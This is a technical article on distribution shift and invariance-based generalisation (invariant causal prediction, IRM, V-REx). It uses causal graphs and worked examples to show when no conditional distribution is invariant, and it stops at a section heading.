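# When no conditional distribution is invariant: distribution shift and the limits of invariance-based generalisation

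## What is an invariant conditional distribution, and why do learning methods look for one?

Supervised learning uses examples of covariates X and a target Y to fit a rule that predicts Y from X. The standard theory assumes that the cases the rule is later used on come from the same distribution as the training examples. Often they do not, and this mismatch is called distribution shift. One large family of methods addresses it by looking for a part of the relation between X and Y that stays the same across settings, in the hope that a relation that has held in several hospitals, countries or years will hold in the next one too. An invariant conditional distribution is a distribution of Y given some covariates, or given a function of them, that is the same in every setting under consideration.

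### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment, or domain, is a setting with its own joint distribution of covariates X and target Y. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Each hospital is an environment, X is the image, optionally with the patient's record, and Y is whether the diagnosis is pneumonia.

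Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between environments while P(Y given X) stays the same. One hospital may treat older patients than another, so its images look different on average, but patients with the same image and record have the same chance of pneumonia at either hospital. Differences in P(X) between real hospitals are large. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* measured them by training classifiers to identify patients' hospitals from their clinical variables. The classifiers reached a mean AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

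Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of images from patients with pneumonia and 20% of images from everyone else. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.31. If an outbreak raises that share to 30%, the probability rises to 0.63, so P(Y given X) has changed even though the disease looks the same in the images.

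P(Y given X) can also change for reasons unrelated to prevalence, and machine-learning papers often call any change in it concept shift. Suppose one hospital reserves its portable scanner for its sickest patients, while another uses a portable scanner for everybody. Traces of the scanner in the image predict pneumonia at the first hospital but not at the second, so a model that learned to rely on them at the first will fail at the second. Invariance-based methods are meant to prevent this kind of failure by making the model ignore the scanner traces and base its predictions on the lungs.

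### Causal graphs and blocked paths

Most of this literature uses structural causal models to say which relations should stay the same when the environment changes. Such a model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. The process an equation describes is called the variable's mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, and the resulting distribution is called an interventional distribution.

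A small example has two causes and two effects:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with variance 1. C2 and the noise terms have mean zero. C1 has a mean m that differs between environments and is −1, 0 and 1 in three training environments. We assume for now that the data contain C1, C2 and X. X and Y share their causes here, but X does not cause Y.

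Two variables in a graph can depend on each other only if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Judea Pearl's d-separation rule, which *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models* states formally, determines whether a path is open or blocked when we condition on a set of variables, meaning that we already know their values. A chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D) is open unless we condition on the middle variable B. A collider (A → B ← D), where B is a common effect of A and D, is blocked unless we condition on B or on anything that B causes. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables we condition on.

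In the example, C1 and C2 are independent causes of X, but by the collider rule each becomes informative about the other once we know X. Suppose X = 2 in the environment with m = 0. If C1 is 3, the other terms in the equation for X must make up the difference of 1, and the expected value of C2 is 0.5. If C1 is 1, the expected value of C2 is −0.5. Given X, the two causes have a correlation of 0.5.

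The graph can include the environment as a variable E, with an arrow into each variable that the environment directly changes. Here the only such arrow is E → C1. P(Y given S) is the same in every environment if S blocks every path from E to Y.

### Invariant sets and invariant representations

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) call a subset S of the covariates invariant if the distribution of Y given S is the same in all training environments. The empty set is invariant if P(Y) is the same in all of them. Prediction in a new environment requires that the distribution of Y given S also be the same there, but training data can only test whether it is the same across the training environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe that no nontrivial statement about unseen environments is possible without an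 assumption of this type.

The direct causes of Y are the natural candidates for an invariant set. The mechanism of Y gives Y as f(direct causes, noise), so when the direct causes are fixed at some value c, Y has the distribution of f(c, noise). This distribution is the same in every environment if f and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere and the noise is independent of the causes. Interventions elsewhere in the system may change how often c occurs, or what Y goes on to affect, but they don't change the distribution of Y given c. The direct causes therefore form an invariant set when the data contain all of them and no intervention changes the mechanism of Y.

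In the two-cause example, Y given C1 and C2 is normal with mean C1 + C2 and variance 1, whatever m is, so the set {C1, C2} is invariant. The set {C1} is also invariant, because C2 has the same distribution in every environment, so Y given C1 always has mean C1 and variance 2. The set {C2} is not invariant, because the mean of Y given C2 is C2 + m, which changes with m.

An invariant representation is a function Φ of the covariates for which P(Y given Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. Φ may select a subset of columns, but it may also combine columns or, with images, be a neural network that turns pixels into features. Such features are useful for images because no individual pixel causes a diagnosis. An older approach instead learns features whose own distribution, P(Φ(X)), is the same in every environment, which can do harm. If pneumonia is three times as common in one hospital as in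 another, a model using those features must predict it equally often in both. Krueger and colleagues make this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020).

### Invariant causal prediction

If the direct causes of Y always form an invariant set, a search for invariant sets should find them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a procedure based on this idea, invariant causal prediction (ICP). The faster version of ICP, for linear models, works as follows.

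1. Take a subset S of the covariates, starting with the empty set. Regress Y on S in the pooled data from all environments and compute the residuals.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and the same variance in every environment. Reject S if the p-value falls below a chosen level α, and accept it otherwise.
3. Do this for every subset, which means 2^p tests for p covariates. Return the covariates that all accepted subsets have in common.

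The method's guarantee comes from the intersection in step 3. The output contains only covariates that belong to every accepted subset, so if the true set of direct causes is accepted, every covariate in the output is a direct cause. A valid test rejects the true set with probability at most α, so this holds with probability at least 1 − α. The output may omit some direct causes. With a single environment, for example, the empty set passes trivially, so the output is empty.

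The two-cause example has eight subsets. With enough data, ICP accepts the four that contain C1 and rejects the other four. The accepted subsets share only C1, so ICP outputs {C1}, which is correct but incomplete. C2 is also a direct cause, but its distribution is the same in every environment, so the environments provide no evidence about it.

ICP is designed to find causes, and the variables it selects can predict Y poorly. Predicting Y from C1 alone gives a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 for C1 and C2 together. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore keep the testing step but choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out data. If all environments are identical, ICP returns the empty set, while their procedure uses every covariate.

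### Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx

Testing subsets is hopeless for images, where the columns are pixels and there are far too many of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the representation instead. Write R_e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, meaning its expected loss there. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w on top of it that solve

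minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimises R_e(v∘Φ) over all v, in every training environment e.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the sum alone. IRM adds the constraint that refitting the top layer on Φ, using only one environment's data, must give the same w in every environment. For squared loss the best w is the conditional mean of Y given Φ(X), so IRM requires that mean to be invariant but lets the spread around it vary. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the principle for classification: with cross-entropy loss and no restriction on w, the constraint requires Y to be independent of the environment given Φ(X).

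Solving this exactly is hard, because every candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a scalar w fixed at 1, and checks whether changing that scalar would help:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If 1 is the best multiplier in environment e, the derivative at 1 is zero and so is the penalty. Otherwise, scaling the prediction up or down would reduce the error in that environment, and the squared derivative measures how strongly the error responds to scaling. The number λ sets the weight of the invariance penalty relative to prediction error.

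Krueger and colleagues took a simpler quantity, the risk itself. Their variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)),

where m is here the number of training environments. With β = 0 this is ERM. As β grows, the method puts up with a higher average loss for the sake of equal losses. The reasoning is that a predictor which leans on something unstable, like the portable scanner, will do better in some environments than in others.

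The two penalties can give opposite results, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. X1 is normal with variance σ², Y equals X1 plus noise of variance σ², and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1, so X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X1 and X2 together gives coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so ERM puts nearly all its weight on the effect. The table gives scores, calculated from the formulas, for two simple predictors, one equal to X1 and the other equal to X2.

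| Predictor | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 | IRMv1 objective | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (cause) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 + 25β |
| X2 (effect) | 1 | 1 | 2 + 8λ | 2 |

IRMv1 ranks the cause first once λ exceeds 3.5. V-REx ranks the effect first at every β, because Y is noisier in one environment than in the other, which makes the causal predictor's risk differ between them. ICP fails here too, because it rejects {X1}, whose residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly when noise levels vary. Their positive result holds only when the noise level is the same in every environment. Under that condition, in a linear model with every cause of Y observed, a predictor with equal risks across three distinct interventions on each covariate must use the causal coefficients.

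V-REx does better than IRM when the covariates also shift. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but mispredicts it in the test. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx clearly beat IRM on variants whose environments also differed in their mix of digits or colours. On the original version the two were close, with test accuracies of 68.7% for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM, against 17.1% for ERM. The task was designed to produce that large gap between ERM and the other two. On four benchmarks from the DomainBed suite, with model settings chosen on training environments only, ERM, IRM and V-REx all came within 1.4 percentage points of one another. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now calls the evidence that it outperforms ERM limited.

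### The worst-case argument

The best reason to want an invariant predictor is a theorem by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues that holds regardless of how well any particular algorithm finds one. For an invariant set of covariates S, they consider all environments in which Y given S has its usual distribution. Everything else may change arbitrarily, including the distribution of the covariates inside and outside S and how those outside S relate to Y. They prove that, under squared loss, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over these environments than the conditional mean of Y given S.

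The proof compares the conditional mean of the target given the covariates in S with any predictor f that uses all covariates. For each environment in the class, it constructs a second in which the covariates in S and the target keep their joint distribution, while the remaining covariates keep their own distribution but become independent of both. This second environment is also in the class. Its remaining covariates carry no information about the target, so f can do no better there than the best predictor from S, which is the conditional mean. The conditional mean ignores the covariates that changed, so it has the same risk in both environments. The risk of f in the second environment is therefore at least the risk of the conditional mean in the first. Since this holds for every environment in the class, the worst-case risk of f cannot be lower than that of the conditional mean.

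When S is the set of direct causes, this becomes the argument for causal prediction. If shifts can change anything except the mechanism of Y, the causal predictor is the safest choice. For example, if an intervention sets X2 to one million, the regression above, with weights 0.09 on X1 and 0.91 on X2, has a squared error of around 8 × 10^11, while the error of the predictor that uses X1 alone remains 10.

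Judging predictors by their worst case over arbitrary shifts is pessimistic, and someone who expects mild shifts may reasonably prefer to use every available correlation. But the invariant predictor sometimes does better on average too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which one covariate is an effect of Y whose strength varies at random between environments. If the strengths average to zero, pooled regression has at least as large an expected error in a new environment as the invariant predictor. If the average is not zero, this holds only when the strengths vary enough. Their experiments fit this pattern. On yeast data, where each test case was a cell with one gene deleted, predicting from an estimated invariant set led to fewer severe errors than pooling when the deleted gene was correlated with the target gene without causing it. On a dataset of school results, where the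 environments probably differed little, it performed about the same as pooling.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that when several stable subsets are available, the full stable set does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. It also gives a condition on the causal graph under which the full set does.

All of this assumes that an invariant set of features or an invariant representation exists. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) states the assumption for subsets of features: at least one subset gives the same distribution of the target in every environment. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states it for representations and calls it the standard premise of invariant prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concede in their conclusion that an invariant set may not always exist. If the hospitals in the pneumonia example applied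 different diagnostic criteria, two patients with the same lungs could receive different diagnoses. Then, as Slavutsky and Blei point out, no function of the X-ray would in general make the diagnosis independent of the hospital.

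## Why can every conditional distribution change at once?

The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if the data contain all of them and the mechanism of Y is the same in every environment. So if no subset of the covariates is invariant, the mechanism of Y differs between environments or a direct cause of Y is missing from the data.

A milder failure can occur even when both conditions hold. The only invariant set may be the empty set, and a predictor built on it gives everyone the same prediction.

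### Reading invariance from a causal graph

The previous section put the environment into the causal graph as a variable E and required a set of covariates to block every path from E to Y. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, instead label individual edges, calling an edge unstable if the strength of the effect it represents can differ between environments. If the whole mechanism of a variable can change, every edge into it is unstable. A variable with no causes in the graph gets an extra unstable edge from a node that represents its mechanism.

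Under their Theorem 1, P(Y given S) is invariant, which they call stable, if the mechanism of Y is stable and no open path from S to Y contains an unstable edge. Taken literally, this criterion is too weak. If S is empty, there are no paths from S to check, so P(Y) would count as stable even when the environment changes a cause of Y. The proof starts from a condition that does work, which is that S blocks every path from E to Y once we add an arrow from E to the variable at the head of each unstable edge.

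This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because effects along open paths can cancel. Leaving cancellation aside for now, there are four common ways the condition fails for every useful set of covariates.

### The mechanism of the target changes

Suppose radiologists grade the shadows on an X-ray from 0 to 10. One hospital diagnoses pneumonia from grade 4 upwards and another from grade 6, so a patient with grade 5 gets the diagnosis only at the first hospital. In the graph, the hospital E has an arrow directly into the diagnosis Y, alongside the arrows from Y's direct causes. No set of covariates can block this path, because there is no variable between E and Y to condition on.

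If both hospitals see the same mix of patients, so that P(X) is the same, no representation Φ(X) of the X-ray gives an invariant conditional distribution of Y either. If 30% of patients receive the diagnosis at the first hospital and 20% at the second, then for any function Φ, these rates are the averages of P(Y = 1 given Φ(X)) over each hospital's patients. If that conditional probability were the same at both hospitals, the averages would be equal, because P(X) is the same. Since the averages differ, the conditional probability must differ too. The same argument applies to any two environments with the same P(X) but different P(Y).

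Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, give a linear example:

Y = a·X1 + X2 + noise

X3 = Y + X1 + noise

X1, X2 and the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coefficient a differs between environments. The best prediction from all three covariates is (a − 1)X1/2 + X2/2 + X3/2. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 where a = 0 and 1.5 where a = 2.

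If we drop X1, the conditional distribution of Y still changes across environments, because the part of Y that X1 explained becomes noise. The mean of Y given X2 alone is X2 in every environment, but the variance is a² + 1, which is 1 where a = 0 and 5 where a = 2. A test of the whole distribution would therefore reject {X2}, although a method that compares only conditional means, such as IRM with squared loss, would accept it.

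### An unobserved cause of the target shifts

Now suppose the mechanism of Y is fixed, but Y has an unobserved parent U besides its observed direct causes C. For an environment e, the law of total probability gives

P_e(Y given C) = ∫ P_e(Y given C, U) · P_e(U given C) dU.

C and U together are all the direct causes of Y, so the first factor is the same everywhere and we can drop its subscript:

P_e(Y given C) = ∫ P(Y given C, U) · P_e(U given C) dU.

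Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use this formula to explain why causal predictors can fail when some causes are missing. The environment now affects only the second factor, the distribution of the unobserved parent given the observed ones, but that is enough to change the left-hand side.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the two factors with panels of people who answer moral questions. X is the question, Y is the answer, and U is the respondent's unrecorded moral outlook. One question is whether to test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who may suffer permanent mental impairment. Suppose 90% of people who judge acts by their outcomes would go ahead, compared with 20% of people who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the outcome. Both panels get the same question, and each group answers it the same way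 on both. But if the outcome-focused group supplies 80% of the answers on one panel and 20% on the other, the share in favour is 76% on the first panel and 34% on the second.

The unobserved parent can also be a step between a covariate and the target. Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model, trained on hospital patients, that predicted death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because they were more likely to go directly to intensive care. But the hospital wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, before any patient has received hospital care. Here U is intensive care, and its distribution given asthma depends on the admission policy. If the covariates had included intensive care, the conditional distribution of death would have been invariant to that policy.

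A hidden intermediate step does not prevent invariance as long as its own mechanism is fixed. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues prove in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) that if there are no hidden common causes, Y has an invariant distribution given its observed parents and the observed parents of the hidden step.

Hidden common causes are more troublesome, because P_e(U given C) can change even if U has the same distribution everywhere. An example by Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, contains these two equations, with H unobserved:

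X2 = −H + noise

Y = X2 + 3H + noise

H and the noise in Y have variance 1 in both training environments, while the noise in X2 has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. Raising X2 by 1 always raises Y by 1, but the slope in a regression of Y on X2 is 1 − 3/Var(X2), which is −0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The slope changes because H strongly affects Y, and X2 is more closely correlated with H when X2 has less noise of its own. In a related result, Borriero and colleagues prove that if X has an observed cause Z and shares a hidden cause with Y, the distribution of Y given X and Z is not invariant.

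Adding covariates usually reduces the problem but does not remove it. A blood test may provide some information about an unrecorded illness U, but unless it determines U exactly, the distribution of U given the test result still depends on how common the illness is in that environment.

### A hidden common cause meets an unstable feature

In the hidden-cause examples so far, the environment altered a cause of Y or the distribution of a hidden cause given the observed ones. It can also do damage by changing a covariate that has no causal effect on Y at all. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from two covariates, whether the patient takes aspirin and whether the patient has chest pain. The graph has these arrows:

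- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease and doctors prescribe aspirin for it
- lung cancer → chest pain
- aspirin → chest pain, because aspirin relieves it
- prescription policy → aspirin

The data do not record smoking. The prescription policy differs between hospitals, and everything else stays the same.

The path policy → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer is blocked at the collider, aspirin, when we condition on nothing. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path, and so does conditioning on chest pain, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. Therefore, of the four possible sets of covariates, only the empty set is invariant.

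Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of patients smoke and that lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, so 2.8% of all patients have it. One hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Two thirds of its aspirin users smoke, and 7% of its aspirin users have cancer. Another hospital gives aspirin to 30% of patients whether they smoke or not, and 2.8% of its aspirin users have cancer, the same as among all patients.

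Using both covariates does not repair this, because

P(cancer given aspirin, pain) ∝ P(cancer given aspirin) · P(pain given cancer, aspirin).

The second factor describes how pain arises and is the same everywhere, but the first was 7% at one hospital and 2.8% at the other. If we know the graph, we can use an interventional distribution to keep the useful second factor and discard the unstable association.

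Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe the same problem in radiology, where a model predicts pneumonia from an X-ray and its style, such as text and colouring. Style depends on the hospital department, which is not recorded in the data, and departments' style preferences can change. Conditioning on either the X-ray or its style opens a path through the unstable edge from department to style, so only P(Y) is invariant.

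### Every covariate is an effect of the target

In many classification problems, Y causes the covariates. A disease causes symptoms, and an object's identity determines much of how it looks in a photograph. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) points out that Y then has no causal parents among the covariates, so a model that follows the advice to predict from the causes of Y has no covariates to use.

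If the environment also alters the mechanism of every covariate, each covariate is a collider on a path Y → X ← E, and conditioning on any of them opens that path. In the previous section's example, 10% of patients had pneumonia, and a patient whose X-ray showed a certain shadow had pneumonia with probability 0.31. Suppose a sharper scanner shows the shadow on 95% of images from patients with pneumonia and 5% of images from other patients, instead of 80% and 20%. The probability of pneumonia given the shadow is now 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68, although the disease is as common as before.

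The empty set remains invariant as long as P(Y) does not change. If an outbreak raises the prevalence, P(Y) changes and the empty set is no longer invariant either. Since Y has no causes in this graph, P(Y) is its mechanism, so a change in prevalence is a change in the mechanism of the target.

This problem is less severe if some covariates are stable. Jiang and Veitch allow only the distribution of a hidden common cause to vary, which leaves part of the covariates with a stable relation to Y. In a photograph of an animal, for example, the animal's shape might have such a relation while the background does not. If P(Y) is also constant, these stable effects of Y can support an invariant predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues likewise expect real sets of predictors to mix causes of Y, effects of Y and confounded variables, and hope that some subset is invariant.

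### The two-cause example with a cause missing

The two-cause example had invariant sets as long as the data contained both causes. From here on C1 is unobserved, as in Zuo and Wang's original model, which leaves the covariates C2 and X and four subsets to check. Y is still C1 + C2 + noise and X is still C1 − C2 + noise. All variances are 1, and the mean m of C1 differs between environments.

With no covariates, the mean of Y is m. Given C2, it is C2 + m, because C2 is independent of C1. Given both covariates, we can compute X + C2, which equals C1 plus noise. The noise and C1 have the same variance, so the best estimate of C1 lies halfway between X + C2 and m. Adding C2 to this estimate gives the mean of Y, (3·C2 + X + m)/2.

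Given X alone, the mean of Y is again m. C1 raises both X and Y, while C2 raises Y and lowers X by the same amount. The two effects cancel exactly, so X alone gives no information about Y within an environment.

The table evaluates these means at C2 = X = 1.

| Covariates used | Mean of Y | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | C2 + m | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X | m | −1 | 0 | 1 |
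| C2 and X | (3·C2 + X + m)/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Every row changes, so no subset is invariant. X is a proxy for C1, but using it together with C2 only halves the effect of m. Whether invariance fails depends on what the environments change. As Zuo and Wang note, {C2} is invariant if the environments only add noise to C2 or to X, because C1 then keeps its distribution.

Could a combination of C2 and X succeed where the subsets fail? Take a linear representation Φ = a·C2 + b·X. In an environment with mean m, Φ has mean bm and variance a² − 2ab + 3b². Its covariance with Y is a, because Y has covariance 1 with C2 and 0 with X. The mean of Y given Φ is therefore

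m + a(Φ − bm)/(a² − 2ab + 3b²).

Collecting the terms in m gives m multiplied by

(a² − 3ab + 3b²)/(a² − 2ab + 3b²).

Invariance requires the numerator to be zero, but it equals (a − 1.5b)² + 0.75b², which is positive unless a and b are both zero. If both are zero, Φ is constant and the mean of Y is m. A representation with two different linear combinations carries the same information as C2 and X together, and the table already rules that out. So no linear representation has an invariant conditional mean.

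Nonlinear representations also fail, and two environments are enough to show this. Suppose the mean of Y given some function of C2 and X were the same quantity h in the environments with m = 0 and m = 1. The average of h in each environment must equal the mean of Y there, so it must rise from 0 to 1. Let L be the probability density of (C2, X) when m = 1 divided by its density when m = 0. The average of h when m = 1 equals the average of h·L when m = 0, so h and L have covariance 1 in the m = 0 environment. L has variance e^0.5 − 1, or about 0.65, in that environment. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the variances, so h must have variance at least 1/0.65, or about 1.54, there.

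But h is the mean of Y given a function of C2 and X, so its variance cannot exceed that of the mean of Y given C2 and X themselves. That mean is (3·C2 + X + m)/2, and its variance is only 1.5. So no such h exists, and no representation of any kind gives an invariant conditional distribution.

### Three degrees of failure

Invariance fails to different degrees in these examples. In the aspirin example, the empty set is still invariant, so the base rate of 2.8% is a valid prediction at every hospital. By the worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, predicting the base rate also minimises the worst-case squared loss if everything except P(Y) may change arbitrarily. But only the prescription policy changes in the example, which allows a far smaller class of environments, so a better predictor may exist for that class.

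In other cases no subset is invariant, not even the empty one, but a representation is. Let C cause Y, let S be a spurious variable (here a single variable, not a subset), and suppose the data contain only the mixtures

X1 = C + S

X2 = C − S.

Let Y = C + noise in two environments. In the first, C has mean 0 and S = Y + noise. In the second, C has mean 1 and S = −Y + noise. C and all the noise terms have variance 1. The table gives the mean of Y.

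| Given | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | X1/2 | 1 − X1/2 |
| X2 | −X2/2 | X2/2 |
| X1 and X2 | X1/2 | X2/2 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (X1 + X2)/2 |

The last row works because (X1 + X2)/2 equals C, the only direct cause of Y. A search over subsets of columns cannot find this average, since each column mixes C with S. Images have the same problem on a larger scale, because each pixel can mix the object with its surroundings.

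The example needs S to depend on Y even when C is known. If S shifted between environments without this dependence, the distribution of Y given X1 and X2 would be invariant. This follows because X1 and X2 together carry the same information as C and S, and because invariance is preserved when a covariate that Y does not influence is added to the direct causes, as Patel proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026).

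The two-cause example and the example of hospitals with different diagnostic criteria are worse, because no representation is invariant in either, not even the constant one. Patel notes that the constant representation is invariant exactly when P(Y) is invariant.

### How cancellation can restore invariance

An open path from E to Y normally means that the conditional distribution changes across environments, but cancellation can prevent this. In a version of Colored MNIST by Slavutsky and Blei, the label depends on whether the digit is even and on its colour. An even digit has label 1 with probability a + r in the first colour and a − r in the second. For odd digits, the probabilities are b + r and b − r. The size of the colour effect, r, is 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 in the training environments. The first colour appears on 5/8 of even digits and 3/8 of odd ones, so the share with label 1 is a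 + r/4 among even digits and b − r/4 among odd ones. Both shares change with r, but if even and odd digits are equally common, the changes cancel and the overall share is (a + b)/2 in every environment.

In this example, the mechanism of Y changes but the empty set is still invariant. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria write that no stable feature set exists when the target's mechanism varies. That is right if the mechanism can change arbitrarily, but the example shows that it need not hold for a restricted family of changes.

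For subsets, such cancellation is rare. If a subset leaves a path from E to Y open, its invariance usually requires an exact equality between the model's parameters. In the Colored MNIST example, a slight excess of even digits would break this equality. Because there are finitely many subsets, parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would normally have zero probability of satisfying any such equality. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that these coincidences don't occur and compare this assumption to faithfulness, the common assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

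Patel needs a similar assumption to prove that the direct causes are the smallest invariant set, but points out that it can fail in ordinary models. For example, if Y's response to its causes levels off, a large shift in one cause can push Y into the flat region, where shifts in the other causes no longer affect it.

Representations offer more room for cancellation, because we can choose the weights to produce it. The two-cause example shows how much depends on the quality of the proxy. Let the noise in X have variance s instead of 1. The condition for an invariant linear representation becomes

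a² − 3ab + (2 + s)b² = 0,

which has a real solution with b ≠ 0 whenever s is at most 1/4. At s = 3/16, for example, one solution is Φ = X + 1.75·C2. Substituting the equation for X gives

Φ = C1 + 0.75·C2 + (noise in X)

Y − Φ = 0.25·C2 + (noise in Y) − (noise in X).

The difference Y − Φ does not depend on C1. Its covariance with Φ is 0.25 · 0.75 − 3/16 = 0, and since C2 and the noise terms are normal, it is independent of Φ. Y therefore equals Φ plus independent noise of variance 1.25, whatever the distribution of C1, so Φ is an invariant representation. Its error of 1.25 is close to the error of about 1.16 achievable by using C2 and X without any constraint in a single known environment. Such a representation exists for a range of noise levels, not just the ones used here.

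A further difference between the environments destroys the invariant linear representation. With b = 1 and r = a − 1, the condition is r(1 − r) = s. If the noise in X has variance 3/16 in one environment and 1/8 in another, no single r satisfies both equations. Each new kind of difference between environments can add an equation, while the number of weights stays the same. Once there are more independent equations than free weights, an invariant linear representation exists only if the parameters happen to satisfy an exact equality. In that sense, having no invariant linear representation is the generic case when environments differ in many ways, but not when the proxy is precise and there is only one kind of shift.

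## What do invariance-based methods return when nothing is invariant?

In the two-cause example with C1 unobserved, no function of the covariates has an invariant relation to Y. Invariance-based methods can still be run, and the example is small enough to calculate what each one returns. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations assume unlimited data, split equally among training environments with m = −1, 0 and 1.

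Take any linear predictor f = a·C2 + b·X + c. Substituting the equations for Y and X gives its error:

Y − f = (1 − b)·C1 + (1 − a + b)·C2 + (noise in Y) − b·(noise in X) − c.

Its risk under squared loss, in the environment where C1 has mean m, is therefore

R(m) = (1 − b)² + (1 − a + b)² + 1 + b² + ((1 − b)m − c)².

ERM minimises the sum of R(m) over the three environments. The solution is 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X, with risk 1.53 + 0.14m². Someone who knew m could do slightly better with (3·C2 + X + m)/2, whose risk is 1.5 in every environment.

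### ICP rejects every subset

For each subset of covariates, ICP fits a pooled regression and compares the residuals between environments.

| Subset | Pooled regression | Mean residual | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | m | 3 |
| C2 | C2 | m | 2 |
| X | 0.18·X | 0.82·m | 3.10 |
| C2 and X | 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X | 0.375·m | 1.53 |

The residual variances do not depend on m, but all four means do, so with enough data ICP rejects all four subsets. ICP outputs the intersection of the accepted subsets. When there are none, that intersection, taken literally, contains every covariate, so a program has to treat this case separately.

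ICP can also return an empty set for a harmless reason: the accepted subsets may have no covariate in common, as happens with a single environment. The confidence sets that Peters and colleagues define for the regression coefficients distinguish this case from one where ICP rejects every subset. They combine the plausible coefficients from all accepted subsets, so they are empty only in the second case. No linear model in these covariates then fits all the environments. Beyond toy examples, ICP also returns an empty set on the bicycle data discussed in the next section.

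ICP is designed to find causes, and when its output is empty it provides no predictor. A common fallback is to predict the training mean of Y, which is 0 here. This prediction has risk 3 + m² and ignores C2, which explains a third of the variance of Y in every environment.

With little data, ICP can name a false cause, which is worse than returning nothing. Its guarantee against this error assumes that the true set of causes passes the test with high probability, and here no such set is available. The mean residual for {C2, X} is the hardest to distinguish from zero. By a rough power calculation, with 25 cases per environment and α = 0.05, ICP rejects {C2, X} less than half the time but usually rejects both subsets without X. When it accepts {C2, X} and rejects those two subsets, it wrongly names X as a cause of Y.

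Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for data with hidden variables. A subset passes if some choice of coefficients gives Y − f the same distribution in every environment, even if this residual is correlated with the covariates. In the two-cause example,

Y − X = 2·C2 + (noise in Y) − (noise in X),

and none of these terms depends on m. So {X} passes, as does {C2, X}, while {C2} and the empty set fail. The output is {X}, which includes the variable that is not a cause and omits the one that is. This does not contradict their theorem, which requires that the environment leave the hidden variables alone. Here the environment shifts C1.

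### Exact IRM has no solution

Exact IRM needs one top layer that is optimal in every environment. By the previous section's calculation, the best top layer for a linear representation of C2 and X has the same slope everywhere, but its intercept changes with m. Arjovsky and colleagues note that in their own example, the regression on no features is invariant but predicts weakly. In the two-cause example, that regression is not invariant either, because the mean of Y is m. The constraint therefore rules out every linear representation, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

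### IRMv1 returns C2 or changes nothing

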